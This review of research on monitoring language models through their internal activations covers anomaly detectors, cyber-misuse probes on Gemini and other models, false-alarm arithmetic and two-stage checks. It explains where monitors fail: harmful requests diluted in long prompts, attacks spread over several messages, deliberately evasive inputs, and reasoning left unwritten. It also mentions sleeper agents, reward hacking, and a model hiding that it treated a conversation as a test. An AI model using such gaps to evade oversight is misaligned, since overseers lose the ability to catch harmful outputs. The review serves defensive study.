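EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* found that detection performance depended largely on the distance between the two groups' average activations. This distance was smaller in Llama. The update calls the results discouraging. As with image classifiers, a novelty monitor can detect only differences that show up in the activations.

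EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also tested methods closer to ARC's idea of checking reasons. These methods estimated how much each part of the model affected its final answer and looked for unusual patterns in those effects. None consistently beat monitors that used only activations. Judging a whole batch of inputs together worked better than judging them one at a time. For example, a score that also used the unlabelled test questions had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral. But a developer who has to collect a batch first may find a problem too late to stop that batch's outputs.

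A more encouraging result for ARC's idea is that Mistral's activations differed between the two groups even when the correct output was the same. The faulty rule sometimes gives the correct answer by chance, and on those questions Mahalanobis distance separated the groups about as well (0.828) as it did when their answers differed (0.790).

The names may explain part of that difference. An earlier version of the test used only "Alice" and "Bob". Switching to 32 names made detection worse or no better on every task but one, so some of the earlier success probably came from recognising a name.

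Johnston and colleagues cite 2022 work in which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used outlier detection to reject harmful or unusual requests. Bai and colleagues found that detection became easier with larger models. In the EleutherAI experiments, however, the more capable model was harder to monitor, and a version of Bai's score did worse than plain Mahalanobis distance.

### A robot that reads gauges

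Novelty monitors did better in a study of an inspection robot, but the unfamiliar cases there were the less dangerous ones. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) wanted a robot that reads industrial gauges to recognise when an inspection was going wrong. They trained two networks to predict the next frame of the robot's video, one on successful inspections and the other on known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. They set a threshold for each network using separate calibration videos, and the system classed any new video that scored above both thresholds as an unknown problem.

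The test set had 45 successes, 37 known failures and 53 videos with unfamiliar problems such as glare and blur. Mahalanobis distance classed every unfamiliar video as unknown at all three thresholds. But Ho and colleagues warn that it tended to overfit the calibration set, so it could reject a valid inspection just because the video looked different.

The paper's accuracy figures also suggest caution. For both successes and known failures, it reports that Mahalanobis distance was 90%, 95% and 100% accurate at thresholds set to accept those same percentages of the calibration videos. No whole number of videos out of 45 or 37 comes to 90% or 95%, so these results can't come from the test set as the paper describes it.

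Overfitting is easy with many features and few examples. If 45 examples have 1,000 features each, they vary in at most 44 directions. A new example will almost certainly differ from them in some of the other 956 directions, where even a tiny difference can produce a very large Mahalanobis distance.

Ho and colleagues found a different score more reliable. It compares the activation the network predicts for the next frame with the actual one. When the thresholds accepted 90% of the calibration videos, the score classified about 91% of each group correctly, but when they accepted 95%, accuracy fell to 77% on unfamiliar videos and 76% on successes.

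At the 95% threshold, this score also gave its result an average of 1.8 to 3.5 seconds before a human observer could tell how the inspection would turn out. The researchers lost that lead in a trial on a real robot, where each classification took about three minutes because they sent the video to an outside computer.

They define the unfamiliar cases as not critical to safety, because glare or blur prevents the robot from taking any reading. The dangerous cases are known failures, in which the robot records a wrong reading. The system needed labelled examples to recognise those failures.

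### Probes for harmful requests

Labelled examples also help with language models, as long as the harm to be detected resembles the harm in the examples. Johnston and colleagues took a probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements and tested whether it could detect when a model was following the faulty rule. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.642, lower than Mahalanobis distance achieved. They had adapted the idea from Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose probes worked much better in 2024 at detecting "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Truth probes also do worse when the topic changes.

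Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes other probes that detect, in real time, when a model exploits a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task.

The most complete account of probes in everyday use comes from Google DeepMind. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google now runs on public versions of Gemini.

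Long prompts caused the most trouble. A simple linear probe averages its score over every token, so a short harmful request has little effect on the average if it comes with a lot of ordinary code. Suppose each of 100 harmful tokens scores 5, each ordinary token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm above 0. With 100 ordinary tokens the average is 2, but with 900,000 it is almost −1.

Using the highest score of any single token avoids this dilution. But a long prompt is more likely to contain a harmless token with a high score. One probe of this type missed only 0.4% of attacks in long prompts but wrongly flagged 7.8% of ordinary long prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. The table compares it with the simple probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged the prompts from their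 text.

| Error | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Short ordinary prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long ordinary prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

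The selected probe did about as well as Flash overall and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because Gemini computes the activations anyway. It was much worse than Flash at catching attacks that built up over several messages.

A probe from Reflection AI keeps a running memory of the conversation, so each token's score also depends on earlier tokens. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained it on more than a million labelled passages from conversations with AI agents. They set its thresholds to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set. On the test set, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations. Kimi K3, a language model that read the same passages as text, caught 72.7% of the harmful ones.

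A language model labeled each passage by answering a series of questions about it. If the answers did not settle whether a passage was harmful, the researchers left it out of training and testing, so the test probably omits many of the hardest cases. The probe also had less of an advantage on isolated requests, which differ from the long conversations it was trained on. It caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, but the text-reading models did better when false alarms had to be rare.

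The probe's false alarm rate depended heavily on the kind of traffic. It flagged 18 of 3,217 harmless coding sessions (0.56%), about a tenth of its rate on the harmless test conversations.

People can also build inputs that a monitor classifies as ordinary, so its error rates on a fixed test set may not hold against someone trying to avoid detection.

### One alarm in a thousand

When unsafe outputs are rare, even a good monitor raises far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose one output in 100,000 is unsafe, and a monitor catches 95% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. With 10 million outputs, the results are:

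| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |

Only 95 of the 100,094 alarms, or about one in a thousand, are correct. Catching the other five unsafe outputs would hardly change that proportion. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one in 105,000 safe outputs.

To be 95% confident that a monitor wrongly flags fewer than one safe case in 100,000, a developer would need to test it on about 300,000 safe cases without a false alarm. A monitor with no false alarms on the 3,217 coding sessions that Alfano and colleagues used could still wrongly flag up to 0.12% of safe sessions. If one coding session in 100,000 were harmful, and a monitor caught every harmful session but wrongly flagged 0.56% of the others, about one in 560 of its alarms would be correct.

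An alarm like this is weak grounds for banning a user, but it can justify a closer look. In the example, the monitor cuts the number of outputs to check from 10 million to about 100,000, and a flagged output is 95 times as likely to be unsafe as an average one. A slower, more expensive check, such as a language model that reads the whole exchange, can then examine the flagged outputs.

Suppose this second check catches 90% of the unsafe outputs it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. It would flag about 1,085 outputs, few enough for people to review, and about 85 of them, or roughly one in 13, would be unsafe. But the two checks together would miss about 15 of the 100 unsafe outputs, while the first alone missed five.

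That calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated. If both tend to flag the same harmless security questions, the second might flag 20% of the first one's false alarms, and only about one alarm in 235 would be right. A developer therefore has to test the second check on outputs that the first has flagged, since its error rate on ordinary traffic could be much lower.

Kramár and colleagues combine a probe with a language model in a similar way. Prompts with low probe scores go through, those with high scores count as attacks, and Gemini classifies the rest. One combination had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. Alfano and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic also pair probes with a more accurate second stage.

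When setting the probe's threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as much weight as the share of attacks missed. Ordinary prompts far outnumber attacks, so each missed attack still counts for much more than each false alarm. If one prompt in 100,000 is an attack, this weighting treats one missed attack as about as bad as 10,000 false alarms.

Alarms from a novelty monitor are harder to follow up than alarms from a cyberattack probe, because the reviewer knows only that an activation is unusual, not what to look for. The inspection robot could zoom in on an unfamiliar blurry image and try again, but few unfamiliar requests to a language model have such a simple fix.

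### Before an output or during it

A warning before the output begins lets a developer prevent it rather than only cut it short. Kramár and colleagues studied only prompts, so their probe's score is available before Gemini writes anything. Johnston and colleagues also took their activations from prompts.

A warning about a prompt doesn't necessarily predict an unsafe output. A probe may correctly flag a harmful request that the model then refuses. The model may also mislead someone who asked an innocent question, and a probe trained on harmful requests would not be expected to flag that prompt.

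Alfano and colleagues built a probe that scores every token of both the request and the reply. Ideally, the score rises during a harmful request, falls if the model refuses, and rises again if the model later starts to help. In their tests, the probe caught a larger share of harmful requests than of harmful assistance, so the evidence that it detects unsafe outputs is weaker.

The system holds back each token until the probe has scored it, to stop harmful text from reaching the user. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing a processor with the model, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

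Text-based monitoring may become less effective as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads only text could therefore miss more of what leads to an unsafe output, which makes monitoring activations more urgent. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cautions in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring methods are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

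Anthropic has developed a method that translates activations into text without using distances or labelled examples of harm. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The better the second model can rebuild it, the more information the description must contain. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped auditors find cases where the model appeared to treat a conversation as a test without saying so. Lindsey writes that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
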